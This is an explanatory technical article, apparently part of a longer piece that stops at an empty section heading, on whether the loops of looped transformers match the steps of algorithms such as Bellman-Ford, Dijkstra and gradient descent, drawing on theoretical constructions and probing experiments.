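# Do the Loops of a Looped Transformer Correspond to the Steps of an Algorithm?

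## Looped transformers and what would count as a step

A looped transformer is a neural network that sends its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it produces an output. An ordinary transformer, the design behind most current language models, sends that state once through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. The looped variant dates from 2018. It attracted little attention for some years, but in 2025 two groups trained looped language models with billions of parameters and reported strong results.

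Looped transformers are appealing partly because they take less storage. A block that runs eight times gives a network as deep as a stack of eight such blocks, with an eighth of the weights. There is also a hunch that, because many algorithms repeat one operation, a looped network might learn them more easily than a network in which every layer is different. If so, each loop (one pass through the block) might carry out one step of the algorithm. Or a loop might carry out several steps at once, or do something that doesn't correspond to a step in any textbook description.

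Many language models write out their reasoning as text, a "chain of thought" that people can inspect. A looped model's intermediate states are long lists of numbers, and *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) points out that these do not correspond to explanations a human can read. If the loops matched the steps of a known algorithm, the people overseeing the model could still use those states as a readable record of reasoning that never appears as text.

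### The block, the hidden state and the loop

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps one vector for each token position, and these vectors together make up the hidden state, which one can picture as a table with a row per position. Each layer rewrites the table in two moves. Attention comes first and lets every row collect information from other rows. Then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes each row on its own. Both moves add their result to what the row already holds:

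$$\hat{X} = X + \mathrm{Attn}(X), \qquad X' = \hat{X} + \mathrm{MLP}(\hat{X})$$

with

$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_Q (XW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) X W_V.$$

The softmax turns match scores between positions into weights that sum to one, and each row receives a weighted average of what the other rows offer. (Real models also rescale the numbers at various points to keep them in range. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, write the layer with four optional rescalings, and which ones a model includes turns out to affect its behaviour under looping.)

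In a single layer, attention can fetch information from any position, but it cannot easily perform a chain of lookups, because each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. The obvious way for a transformer to follow a trail of pointers is therefore to use successive layers, which is why depth matters for algorithms with many sequential steps.

A block is one or more layers in a row. Weight tying means using the same weights at more than one place in the computation, and a looped transformer ties the weights of every pass through its block. Its update is

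$$h(t+1) = F(h(t), e),$$

where $h(t)$ is the hidden state after $t$ loops, $F$ is the shared block and $e$ is the embedded input, meaning the vectors that stand for the original tokens. The number of loops a model gets, in training or at test time, is its loop budget. Its effective depth is the number of layers in the block multiplied by the number of loops, so a four-layer block looped eight times has effective depth 32.

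Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained that model alongside an untied transformer with 32 separate layers. The looped model has 3.22 million parameters and the untied one 25.72 million, but both evaluate 32 layers for every input, so looping saves storage but not computation. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, argue for this reason that a model with 2.6 billion parameters and four loops should be compared with an ordinary model of about 10.4 billion parameters.

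Designers have added several things to this bare scheme, and most of them bear on whether a loop could be a step.

Looped transformers differ in how they use the original input, the $e$ in the update. Some feed it into the block again at every loop, which is called input injection, while others supply it only at the start and rely on the hidden state to carry it forward. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) justifies injection by analogy with gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps that reduce some measure of error. Gradient descent has to use the data at every step. If the data entered only through the initial guess, the outcome would depend on where the process began, and the process would not be stable. The paper's model joins the hidden state and the embedded input end to end, then uses a learned matrix to reduce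 the result to the usual width.

Another addition is the loop embedding, a vector that differs from loop to loop and so marks which loop is running. Sesodia and colleagues add a learned loop embedding to the hidden state before each loop (and use no input injection). The block can then do one thing in loop 2 and another in loop 7 with the same weights. Geiping and colleagues tried a block that takes the loop number as an input, but dropped it because the resulting models failed to extrapolate. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) notes that "Sharing weights does not guarantee the same algorithm". Even a block with no marker can act differently from loop to loop, because the hidden state it receives keeps changing.

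Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026), in *How to Loop Your Transformer*, give each loop its own small correction to the shared weights. In 300-million-parameter models, the corrections add 1.1 to 4.3 per cent to the non-embedding parameter count. They help only marginally with two loops but clearly with four or eight. This is mild evidence that, at least on ordinary text, later loops do better when they need not perform exactly the same operation as earlier ones.

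Many models also put untied layers before and after the looped block, usually called the prelude and coda. *LoopCD* (2026) writes this as $(p, k \otimes d, l)$, for $p$ prelude layers, $k$ looped layers run $d$ times, and $l$ coda layers. Such a model stores $p + k + l$ layers and computes $p + kd + l$. The outer layers make the steps harder to number, because a prelude may do some of the work before loop 1 begins and a coda may finish the work after the last loop.

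The order of the layers can vary too. Gao and colleagues run each layer of their Loopie models twice before moving to the next, so three layers run in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Most other looped language models run 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. Only this latter order has complete passes through a block that one could try to match with an algorithm's steps.

### The Universal Transformer, Huginn and Ouro

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) introduced the design. On each loop, the network adds an embedding of position and loop number, then updates the vectors at all positions in parallel, first by attention and then by a function that is the same for every position and loop. One version also learns when to stop updating each position. The design was motivated by the failure of ordinary transformers at simple tasks that older recurrent networks handle easily, such as copying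 strings longer than those in training. On a set of question-answering puzzles, Dehghani and colleagues saw attention sharpen around the relevant facts from loop to loop, and they suggested that the updates could be viewed as steps of multi-hop reasoning. This is weak evidence, because attention would also sharpen if the network were only becoming more confident in an answer.

Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn-3.5B, which has 3.5 billion parameters, on about 800 billion tokens of text. It has two prelude layers, a looped block of four layers and two coda layers. At its typical budget of 32 loops, the looped block has an effective depth of 128, or 132 with the outer layers, which Geiping and colleagues include. The hidden state starts as random noise, and the block receives the input again at every loop. During training, the team drew the number of loops at random from a distribution with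 a mean of about 32, in which most draws fall below the mean and a few lie far above it. The block therefore had to produce a state that the coda could use after very different numbers of loops. To save memory, the team also backpropagated through only the last eight loops. In a run of 32 loops, the first 24 therefore receive no gradient, and what they do is a by-product of weights adjusted for the end of the run.

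Ouro, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), loops its whole stack, but only four times. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48, which gives effective depths of 96 and 192. Training began with eight loops, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated, so the team cut the number to four. Ouro has no prelude or input injection, but it has an output layer and an exit gate at every loop. The training objective scores the next-token prediction after each loop, weighted by the gate's probability of stopping there. Because every loop is trained to produce the complete answer, the objective favours a series of improving drafts and does not reward a loop for holding a partial result that is useless as a prediction.

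### Bellman-Ford, round by round

We can only tell whether a loop corresponds to a step if we know the algorithm's steps exactly. The Bellman-Ford algorithm is a convenient example. It finds the shortest distance from a starting node to every other node in a road network.

Take a start S and three other nodes, A, B and C. The roads are S–A with length 4, S–B with length 1, B–A with length 2, A–C with length 1 and B–C with length 5. Every node keeps an estimate of its distance from S. At the outset S has 0 and the others have infinity. In each round, every node looks at its neighbours' estimates from the previous round, adds the length of the connecting road, and keeps the smallest number it finds, its own old estimate included:

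$$d_{t+1}(v) = \min\Big(d_t(v),\ \min_{u}\big[d_t(u) + w(u,v)\big]\Big).$$

| After round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | ∞ |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Round 1 reaches only the neighbours of S. In round 2, A's estimate falls to 3 because the route through B is shorter (1 + 2 = 3), while C's estimate is calculated from A's old one and comes to 4 + 1 = 5. In round 3, C's estimate is calculated from A's new one and falls to 4. After $k$ rounds, each node holds the length of the shortest route from S that uses at most $k$ roads. The correct values spread outwards from S, with B settled after one round, A after two and C after three. The frontier is the boundary between settled and unsettled positions.

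The rule has the same form as the update of a looped transformer. The estimates correspond to $h(t)$, the list of roads to $e$, and the min-rule to $F$. The rule also needs the road lengths in every round, which is a simple example of why input injection is useful.

Round 4 changes nothing, and no later round will. A state is a fixed point if applying the rule again leaves it unchanged, so that $F(h, e) = h$. Bellman-Ford proceeds in steps and still converges to a fixed point, so a hidden state that settles down doesn't show that the model is refining an answer rather than executing steps. Some other stepwise procedures have no fixed point. Sesodia and colleagues have their models follow a cycle of nodes for a given number of hops, and there the rule "move to the next node" would, on its own, continue past the answer.

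What counts as a step also depends on the version of the algorithm. The rounds above are synchronous, meaning that all nodes update at once from old values. If the nodes instead updated one at a time in the order B, A, C, each using the latest values, a single sweep would give (3, 1, 4). Both versions end with the same distances, so they can be distinguished only by their intermediate values.

### Four accounts of what a loop does

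Suppose a looped transformer returns the right distances on graphs like this one. Several different things could be going on inside it.

Much of the appeal of looped models comes from the idea that each loop performs one step of an algorithm. The best-known theoretical support for this idea is a proof in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) that $T$ loops can simulate $T$ steps of written chain of thought. The proof establishes that suitable weights exist, but training may still find others. If each loop does perform one step, the hidden state in the Bellman-Ford example should contain (4, 1, ∞) after the first loop and (3, 1, 5) after the second, and a model stopped after two loops should give 5 as the distance to C. Extra loops have no effect once Bellman-Ford has converged, but on the hop task they should carry the model past its target unless it has also learned when to stop.

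A loop may instead complete several steps. A block of four layers has room for more than one lookup, so it could run two rounds per loop and leave (3, 1, 5) after loop 1 and (3, 1, 4) after loop 2. The values (4, 1, ∞) would then never appear at the end of a loop, though they might appear between layers within one. The number of steps per loop can also vary. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* describes a model with a two-layer block that had to make eight hops in six loops, and some loops advanced faster than others. Extra loops left its answer in place, so the model was doing something beyond applying the hop rule alone. The number of steps per loop may also depend on how many loops the model had in training, and a model that learned to complete more steps per loop should fall further short when one loop is removed.

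On the refinement account, every loop holds a rough version of the entire answer and makes it a little better. Geiping and colleagues had something like this in mind with their comparison to gradient descent, and Zhu and colleagues describe one common view of looping as a latent chain of thought that "progressively refines the representation". Intermediate states would then be approximations that improve everywhere at once, say (3.6, 1.2, 4.9) and then (3.1, 1.0, 4.2), with no frontier. Stopping early would give a vaguer answer to the whole problem, where a stepwise model would give an exact answer to part of it. Additional loops would help less and less and finally not at all. From a distance Bellman-Ford looks rather like this, since C goes from 5 to 4. The difference is that anyone can compute the 5 in advance. (The line is not perfectly sharp. Gradient descent is an algorithm with steps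 of its own, and if someone could write down the exact update that a refining model applies, refinement would turn into a case of one step per loop.)

The fourth account comes from research on ordinary language models, whose layers tend to specialise by depth. Roughly, early layers mix information between positions, later ones build representations that are useful for the task, and the last ones narrow down the next token. Blayney and colleagues propose that a looped model repeats this whole sequence in every loop. What a layer does should then depend on its place in the block and hardly at all on which loop it is in, and there is no reason for the state at the end of loop 2 to match round 2 of an algorithm. If the model settles, the state after each layer reaches its own fixed point, different from those of the other layers, and the hidden state goes through the same cycle of states in every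 loop. An unstable model should drift instead.

These accounts can overlap, since a model might repeat the same stages in every loop and use each repetition to advance the frontier by one node. They assume that the end of a loop is significant, which may not be true. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) contrasts two readings of weight tying, "a deeper transformer that happens to reuse weights" and "one programme run repeatedly". On the first reading, an intermediate distance could appear after the 5th or 27th of the 32 layer evaluations, regardless of where each loop ends.

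Step alignment is a stable match between loops and the successive steps of a named algorithm. To be stable, the match must hold across inputs, because with enough candidate algorithms one can always find something that fits a single run. Alignment is more informative about looping itself when it arises under final-answer supervision, where trainers score only the model's output. Under step supervision, they also score its intermediate results, and *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) lists this among the ways to impose alignment from outside.

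### Reading the hidden state

Nobody can see a distance of 5 by looking at a vector with hundreds of entries. Researchers mostly rely on three instruments.

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to read a quantity, such as the current estimate for C, from the hidden state. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

Early readout, also known as the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to the hidden state before the last loop. It needs no extra training, but it can miss information that the model stores in a form its output layer does not decode. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) used it on Huginn and found little evidence of a structured hidden chain of reasoning, but did not rule one out.

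Activation patching replaces part of the hidden state with the corresponding part from another run, then runs the remaining loops. If the output changes as it would under the algorithm, later computation depends on the replaced part.

In the road network, the second run could use the same graph with the road B–A shortened from 2 to 1. After two rounds, A's estimate in that run is 2. The test then replaces A's vector in the original run after loop 2 with A's vector from the second run, and changes nothing else. A model that performs one round of Bellman-Ford per loop should then give C a distance of 3, because 2 + 1 is less than 5. If it still outputs 4, either the later loops did not use the number that a probe can read at A, or they used a second copy of it stored somewhere else.

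## Proofs of what one loop can compute

Researchers can also study a loop without training it, by choosing the weights themselves and proving that the resulting network computes what they want. Such a construction shows what a loop can compute, but not whether training would find weights that compute it. Most of the theory of looped transformers consists of constructions, and only a small part concerns the weights that training tends to produce.

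### One instruction per loop

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) designed a looped transformer that works like a very small computer. Its hidden state is divided into three regions, which hold the program, the memory, and a scratchpad for calculations. Each position carries an identifying code, which the program uses as an address.

The computer has a single instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c), which subtracts the number at address a from the number at address b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction c. Otherwise it goes on to the next instruction. If a holds 3 and b holds 5, one loop stores 2 in b and the program goes on. If the program later returns to this instruction, another loop stores −1 in b and the program jumps to c. Programs that use only SUBLEQ can compute anything an ordinary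 computer can, given enough memory.

In each loop, the block copies the numbers it needs from memory to the scratchpad, works out the result there, copies it back and updates its place in the program. Nine layers are enough for this, however long the program is. Giannou and colleagues also built versions whose instruction can do more, such as multiply matrices. With 13 layers, these versions can invert a matrix or train a small neural network by gradient descent.

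This is the clearest case of one step per loop, but each step is a machine instruction. One round of Bellman-Ford involves many additions and comparisons, so it would take many loops on this computer. The result does not depend on attention, since *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) gives a similar proof for a looped 23-layer network without it. Giannou and colleagues warn that their design "shares no similarities with how real-world language models are trained".

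### Dijkstra's algorithm in the hidden state

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2024), in *Simulation of Graph Algorithms with Looped Transformers*, wrote down weights for four standard graph algorithms. One is Dijkstra's algorithm, which solves the same shortest-path problem as Bellman-Ford. It repeatedly picks the unvisited node with the smallest distance estimate, marks it as visited, and checks whether going through that node shortens the route to any of its neighbours.

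The hidden state is a table. Its top row holds the variables for the whole run, such as the current node, that node's distance and a flag that marks when to stop. Below it, each node has its own row with its estimated distance, its predecessor on the best route and a visited flag. Further columns hold position codes and scratch space. The graph is kept outside the table. Extra attention heads multiply their output by the matrix of road lengths, so the block can look up a road in any loop without using wider layers for larger graphs.

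Take the road network from the Bellman-Ford example just after the algorithm has visited S, when the estimates are 4 for A, 1 for B and infinity for C. The algorithm picks B next, and the block performs this update:

| Node | Old estimate | Road from B | Distance through B | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| C | ∞ | 5 | 6 | 6 |

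To fill the "Road from B" column, an attention head compares B's position code with every node's code, finds the match and extracts B's roads. All rows then add, compare and overwrite at the same time. The comparison "is $c$ less than $d$?" has to come from the MLP, which can only build continuous functions. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore approximate it as

$$\frac{\phi(d-c) - \phi(d-c-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon},$$

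where $\phi(x)$ is $x$ for positive $x$ and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The formula gives exactly 1 when $d$ exceeds $c$ by at least $\varepsilon$ and exactly 0 when it does not exceed $c$ at all. For A, $c = 3$ and $d = 4$, so the result is 1 and the new estimate replaces the old one.

C's estimate goes from 6 to 4 under Dijkstra, but from 5 to 4 under Bellman-Ford. Finding a 6 with a probe would therefore be evidence for Dijkstra, and finding a 5 would be evidence for Bellman-Ford.

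Dijkstra's steps don't match the loops one to one, however. Before each update, the algorithm must find the unvisited node with the smallest estimate, which the construction does by inspecting one node per loop. During the search, flags stop the rest of the block from changing anything. One Dijkstra step on a graph of $n$ nodes therefore takes about $n$ loops, and the small network above needs roughly 16 loops for its four visits. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that their transformer simulates every step of a version of Dijkstra that they rewrote so that each step fits in a single loop.

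The same search is also part of their breadth-first search, which visits nodes in order of discovery, and their depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before turning back. Each newly discovered node receives a priority number. These numbers rise with each discovery in breadth-first search, so the oldest node comes first, and fall in depth-first search, so the newest does. The fourth algorithm, Kosaraju's, runs depth-first search twice to find groups of nodes that can all reach one another. The blocks have 17 layers for Dijkstra's algorithm and breadth-first search, 15 for depth-first search and 22 for Kosaraju's algorithm.

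The same weights work for graphs of different sizes, up to limits set by finite precision. The position codes are points on a circle, so if the smallest angle the machine can handle is $\hat\delta$, a graph can have at most $2\pi/\hat\delta$ nodes. The if-then operation works only for values up to a chosen maximum $\Omega$. For Dijkstra's algorithm, $\Omega$ and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ together limit the length of the shortest paths. For the two searches, $\Omega$ limits the number of nodes because the priority numbers grow with every discovery. Kosaraju's algorithm can handle only a third as many nodes. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis ran their hand-set weights with an angle of 0.01, which allows 628 nodes, and with $\Omega = 100{,}000$. The networks made no errors on test graphs of 64 nodes, though they needed extra rounding operations to stop small numerical errors from building up.

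Back de Luca and Fountoulakis were much less successful at recovering such weights by training. The if-then operation jumps suddenly between values, and the better a network approximates the jump, the narrower the region of good weights becomes. They started training from the correct weights for this one operation, disturbed by random noise of about one ten-millionth, and still could not recover them. This is good evidence that a trained model will not contain this construction. It is weaker evidence against learning algorithms that avoid sudden jumps, and they suspect that models which generalise well may have found some. Bellman-Ford could be one, because its central operation is continuous and an MLP can compute it exactly: $\min(a,b) = a - \phi(a-b)$.

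### Simulating a written chain of thought

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* proves that a looped transformer can use $m$ loops to produce the same output as an ordinary $L$-layer transformer that writes $m$ tokens of reasoning. The looped block needs only a constant number of extra layers and attention heads, plus a somewhat wider hidden state.

The looped model receives the input followed by $m$ blank positions. In the first loop, it computes the first reasoning token and passes it to the first blank position. Each later loop uses the tokens computed so far to compute the next one. The block uses a counter to determine which position is due. It processes every position in every loop, but the construction discards the results for positions that are not yet due. The construction therefore computes the tokens serially, although the block could do useful work at all positions in parallel.

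Another theorem in the same paper shows that a single looped layer can imitate any transformer, including one in which every layer does something different. This weakens the intuition that shared weights favour a repeated step. However, the looped layer is wider: to imitate $R$ distinct layers, it has $R$ times as many attention heads and about $R$ times as many MLP units, which is enough to hold all of them side by side.

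### Following eight links in three loops

Suppose the links between ten nodes form the cycle 0 → 3 → 7 → 1 → 9 → 4 → 6 → 2 → 8 → 5 → 0. The task is to start at 0 and follow eight links, which leads to node 8.

Following one link per loop takes eight loops, but pointer doubling takes only three. In each loop, every node replaces its pointer with the pointer of the node it currently points to. At first, node 0 points to 3 and node 3 points to 7, so after loop 1 node 0 points to 7, two links away. By then node 7 points to 9, so after loop 2 node 0 points to 9, four links away. Node 9 now points to 8, so after loop 3 node 0 points to 8, which is eight links away and is the answer.

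| After loop | One link per loop: node reached | Doubling: node 0's pointer | Links covered by doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | | |

Each round composes the map with itself, so the number of links covered doubles. This requires keeping every node's pointer up to date, even though the question concerns only node 0. Doubling therefore performs 30 lookups here, compared with eight for the serial method, but a transformer can do ten lookups in parallel.

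A looped block could implement either method, and the two blocks would be very similar. Both use attention to fetch one item from the row that a pointer refers to. The serial block fetches that row's original link, which is part of the input $e$, while the doubling block fetches that row's current pointer, which is part of the hidden state $h(t)$. Eight links suit doubling because eight is a power of two; for six links, the model would have to combine the two-link and four-link maps. Removing the last loop leaves the serial model one link short, at node 2, and the doubling model four links short, at node 9.

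Doubling appears in several proofs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, use it to decide whether a graph contains a path from one node to another. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if there is a path from $i$ to $j$ of at most $2^\ell$ links. Then

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff \text{there is a } k \text{ such that } B_\ell(i,k) \text{ and } B_\ell(k,j).$$

A path of up to 16 links consists of two paths of up to eight links that meet at some node $k$. The looped block has two layers. The first checks every triple $(i,k,j)$, and the second collects the results for each pair $(i,j)$. A graph of $n$ nodes needs $\log_2 n$ loops, rounded up, so ten loops are enough for 1,000 nodes, whereas a search that advances one link per loop might need 999.

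The construction saves depth but needs much more width, because it uses a blank token for every triple of nodes, or a billion tokens for 1,000 nodes. The proof also assumes an idealised attention that attends only to the best-matching positions. Each layer adds its output to what a row already holds, so the construction has to erase intermediate values as it goes to keep leftovers from one loop from corrupting the next. If a model did the same, a probe placed at the end of a loop could not detect the erased values.

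Merrill and Sabharwal obtain a similar result for regular languages, the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise. In their construction, the block combines neighbouring stretches of the input into longer and longer ones. They also trained transformers on a hard task of this kind, tracking a series of shuffles of five objects. The depth required grew by about 4.8 layers each time the sequence length doubled, compared with 4 in their construction for untied transformers and 8 in the looped one. So training can find solutions whose depth grows as slowly as the theory allows. But the trained models were untied, and the experiment measured only their accuracy, so it doesn't show which intermediate results they computed.

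*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* contains both kinds of proof. Besides the serial simulation of chain of thought, it shows that a single looped layer can compose $n$ elements of a group in about $\log_2 n$ loops. A group is a set of operations, such as shuffles, that one can combine and undo. A looped layer can also make $p$ hops through a string of letters in about $\log_2 p$ loops. In the paper's experiments, a trained one-layer block answered 99.5 per cent of 32-hop questions correctly after six loops. The block cannot have been making one hop per loop, but the score alone doesn't prove that it doubled the number of hops with each loop.

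Xu and Sato (2025), in *To CoT or To Loop?*, represent a computation as a graph in which each node is a small operation and each arrow shows that one operation needs the result of another. A chain of thought works through the operations one at a time, so the number of written steps grows with the size of the graph. In each loop, a looped transformer can perform all the operations whose inputs are ready, so the number of loops grows with the graph's depth, the length of its longest chain of dependencies. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, and the graph has depth three if they are added in pairs or seven if they are added to a running total. Because graphs of different depths can produce the same answer, the task alone doesn't determine how many loops are necessary.

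Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, Xu and Sato prove that looped transformers can solve some problems that chain of thought cannot solve in the same number of steps, when that number grows only as a power of $\log n$. But their setup gives the looped model two other advantages. Each position can use information from every other position, while a token in their chain of thought can use only the tokens before it, and the looped block's computation may depend on which loop it is in. Chain of thought has the advantage on tasks that require random sampling from many valid solutions, because it can choose its tokens at random, while the looped model in their analysis is deterministic.

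### Gradient descent as the best solution

*Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) examines which weights give the lowest possible training loss. The task is linear regression inside a prompt. The model sees $n$ examples, each a vector $x_i$ with a number $y_i = w^\top x_i$, and must predict the number for a new vector. The hidden coefficients $w$ change from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the examples.

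For this task, gradient descent starts from $w_0 = 0$ and repeats the update

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{n} A X (y - X^\top w_t).$$

The matrix $X$ contains the example vectors, and the bracket contains the errors that the current guess makes on them. $A$ is the preconditioner, a matrix that adjusts the size of the correction in each direction. The looped model never stores $w_t$ explicitly. After $t$ loops, the entries that originally held the numbers $y_i$ hold the remaining errors, and the entry for the new vector holds the current prediction with its sign reversed.

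The states of this model would look just like refinement, even though each loop carries out exactly one step of a known algorithm. In the one-dimensional case with $A = 1$ and a prompt in which the average of $x_i^2$ is 0.8, each loop removes 80 per cent of the remaining error, which leaves 20 per cent after the first loop, 4 per cent after the second and 0.8 per cent after the third.

Gatmiry and colleagues prove that a model with $L$ loops reaches its lowest loss with weights that perform $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent. The best preconditioner is close to the inverse of the data's covariance matrix. This goes further than an existence proof because it identifies weights that minimise the training loss, and because that loss scores only the final prediction. They also prove that an idealised form of training, with infinitely small updates, gets close to this solution despite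 an irregular loss surface.

The assumptions are restrictive. The model has one attention layer without a softmax and no MLP, and the data are Gaussian and noise-free. The proof about training also assumes that inputs vary equally and independently in all directions, and it fixes one group of weights at zero. The characterisation of the best weights requires very long prompts. With two loops and ten-dimensional inputs, it requires more than 650 million examples, although in experiments the weights approached the predicted values with far fewer.

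The most important restriction is that Gatmiry and colleagues fix most of the weights in advance, leaving only $A$ and a vector $u$ free. When $u$ is zero, every choice of $A$ gives one step of gradient descent per loop. The theorem shows that $u$ should be zero and identifies the best $A$, but the model had few opportunities to learn a different kind of algorithm, far fewer than a transformer with free weights, a softmax and an MLP would have.

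Later work also qualifies the result. According to *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025), the original guarantee on the loss was no better than a single step can achieve. That paper proves a stronger guarantee, under which two or more loops beat a single layer. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) shows that a looped linear transformer can run many steps without needing exponentially many examples, if the examples cover the different directions evenly enough.

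In Gatmiry and colleagues' experiments, models trained with two or five loops kept improving when run for more loops, even on data with a different covariance. A model that had learned a usable update rule should do this.

The best update rule need not be ordinary gradient descent, however. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) worked out the case of two loops and two-dimensional inputs. With fewer than 15 examples in the prompt, the best preconditioner only stretches or shrinks the gradient along each axis. With 15 or more, it also rotates the gradient. Each loop still performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, but a comparison with ordinary gradient descent would show the hidden states moving in the wrong direction.

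## Shortest paths and graph search, with and without step supervision

Some trained neural networks follow Bellman-Ford round by round, but they are graph neural networks, not transformers. These networks store a vector for each node and update it in every pass with messages from the node's direct neighbours, so information travels only one road per pass. Bellman-Ford also spreads distances one road per round. If every route from the start to a node uses at least three roads, the network needs at least three passes to compute that node's distance. Attention can connect any two positions in a single layer, so a transformer could complete several rounds at once or use a method that has no rounds.

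### Scoring every round

In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained graph neural networks to imitate the individual steps of textbook algorithms, as part of a field called neural algorithmic reasoning. Their network applies a single layer, the processor, with the same weights at every step. An encoder turns each node's current estimate into a vector, the processor passes messages, and a decoder converts the result into a new estimate and a predecessor, the neighbour through which the best route so far arrives. The next step can use these outputs as inputs.

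Training compares the model's output at every step with the algorithm's output at the same step. In the small road network with nodes S, A, B and C, the model would have to give A a distance of 4 with predecessor S after step 1, then a distance of 3 with predecessor B after step 2.

Veličković and colleagues trained the networks on Bellman-Ford and breadth-first search together, using graphs of 20 nodes, and tested them on graphs of up to 100. For breadth-first search, the task was to mark every node reachable from the start. The best processor, which combined incoming messages by taking their maximum, had an average accuracy over all steps of 100 per cent at 20 and 50 nodes and 99.9 per cent at 100. The predecessors in Bellman-Ford were harder to predict. Each cell in the table gives the average accuracy over all steps, followed by the accuracy after the last step, both in per cent.

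| What training scored | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step of both algorithms | 97.1 / 96.8 | 94.7 / 93.9 | 90.9 / 88.8 |
| Every step of Bellman-Ford only | 82.4 / 78.3 | 78.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 81.1 |
| Final predecessors only | 79.0 / 95.6 | 83.8 / 85.9 | 79.8 / 78.8 |
| Every step of both, with attention over all nodes | 67.3 / 64.0 | 50.5 / 48.5 | 43.1 / 41.8 |

The top row shows that a repeated processor can learn Bellman-Ford's rounds and still carry them out fairly well on graphs five times larger. Because training rewarded the processor for each round, this doesn't show that it would find them by itself.

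The network trained only on final predecessors is more informative about that. At 20 nodes, its final answers were almost as good as those in the top row, but its intermediate predecessors agreed with Bellman-Ford much less often. It may have computed the answers another way, or its decoder, which was never trained on intermediate states, may have decoded them incorrectly. Step supervision on Bellman-Ford alone gave worse final answers at 20 and 50 nodes than no step supervision. Most of the benefit of step supervision appeared only when the network also learned breadth-first search.

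The attention version in the bottom row is the most like a looped transformer of these networks, and it did badly. Bellman-Ford has to pick one neighbour, which a maximum can do exactly, whereas a softmax blends in the others. Veličković and colleagues tried to sharpen the attention weights, but the maximum still did better. This is only weak evidence about looped transformers, because the network had a single layer and 32 numbers per node.

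In 2022, the CLRS benchmark extended the approach to 30 algorithms from the textbook by Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein. CLRS supplies the intermediate results of each algorithm as "hints". For bubble sort, a hint contains the current order of the list and the two elements the algorithm compares next.

In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained one repeated two-layer graph neural network on seven CLRS algorithms at once, using graphs of at most 16 nodes. On graphs of 80 nodes, it scored 98.3 per cent on breadth-first search, 82.6 per cent on Bellman-Ford and 36.4 per cent on depth-first search. These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because the network had to share its weights among seven tasks, and He and colleagues built it to study how it works internally rather than to get the highest scores. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph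 Neural Networks* (2026) gives theorems on learning breadth-first search, depth-first search and Bellman-Ford.

### Sorting without hints

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) examined what happens without hints. One of their examples is insertion sort, which builds a sorted list by inserting one element at a time. In CLRS, the answer to a sorting problem is a set of pointers, one from each element to its predecessor in sorted order. For lists of 64 elements, they checked how many pointers already matched the model's final output after each processor step.

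With hints, the pointers settled partly in sequence, as one would expect from insertion sort. Without hints, almost all of them reached their final values in the first few steps. This is possible because each element's predecessor is the largest element smaller than itself, so a processor that compares all pairs could find every predecessor at once. The experiment shows that, without hints, the model did not insert elements one by one, but it doesn't identify the method the model used.

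The model trained with hints has separate decoders for the hints and the final output. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova applied both decoders to the same intermediate states and found that the results did not agree well. They suggest that the model may treat the hints as a separate task with little direct bearing on the answer. If so, an observer could read a perfect insertion sort from the hidden state while the answer came from some other computation. Activation patching on the intermediate pointers could test this.

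Their improved model without hints reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 98.7 per cent on sorting, compared with 95.2 per cent for the previous best. Removing the hints was one of several changes. They kept the channel that normally feeds predicted hints back into the processor, but let the model learn what to send through it. They also removed unnecessary position codes and trained the model to have similar internal states for any two lists with the same relative order. This training builds in the fact that only the order of the numbers matters for sorting, but it does not specify which steps to take.

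### A Bellman-Ford circuit in a graph neural network

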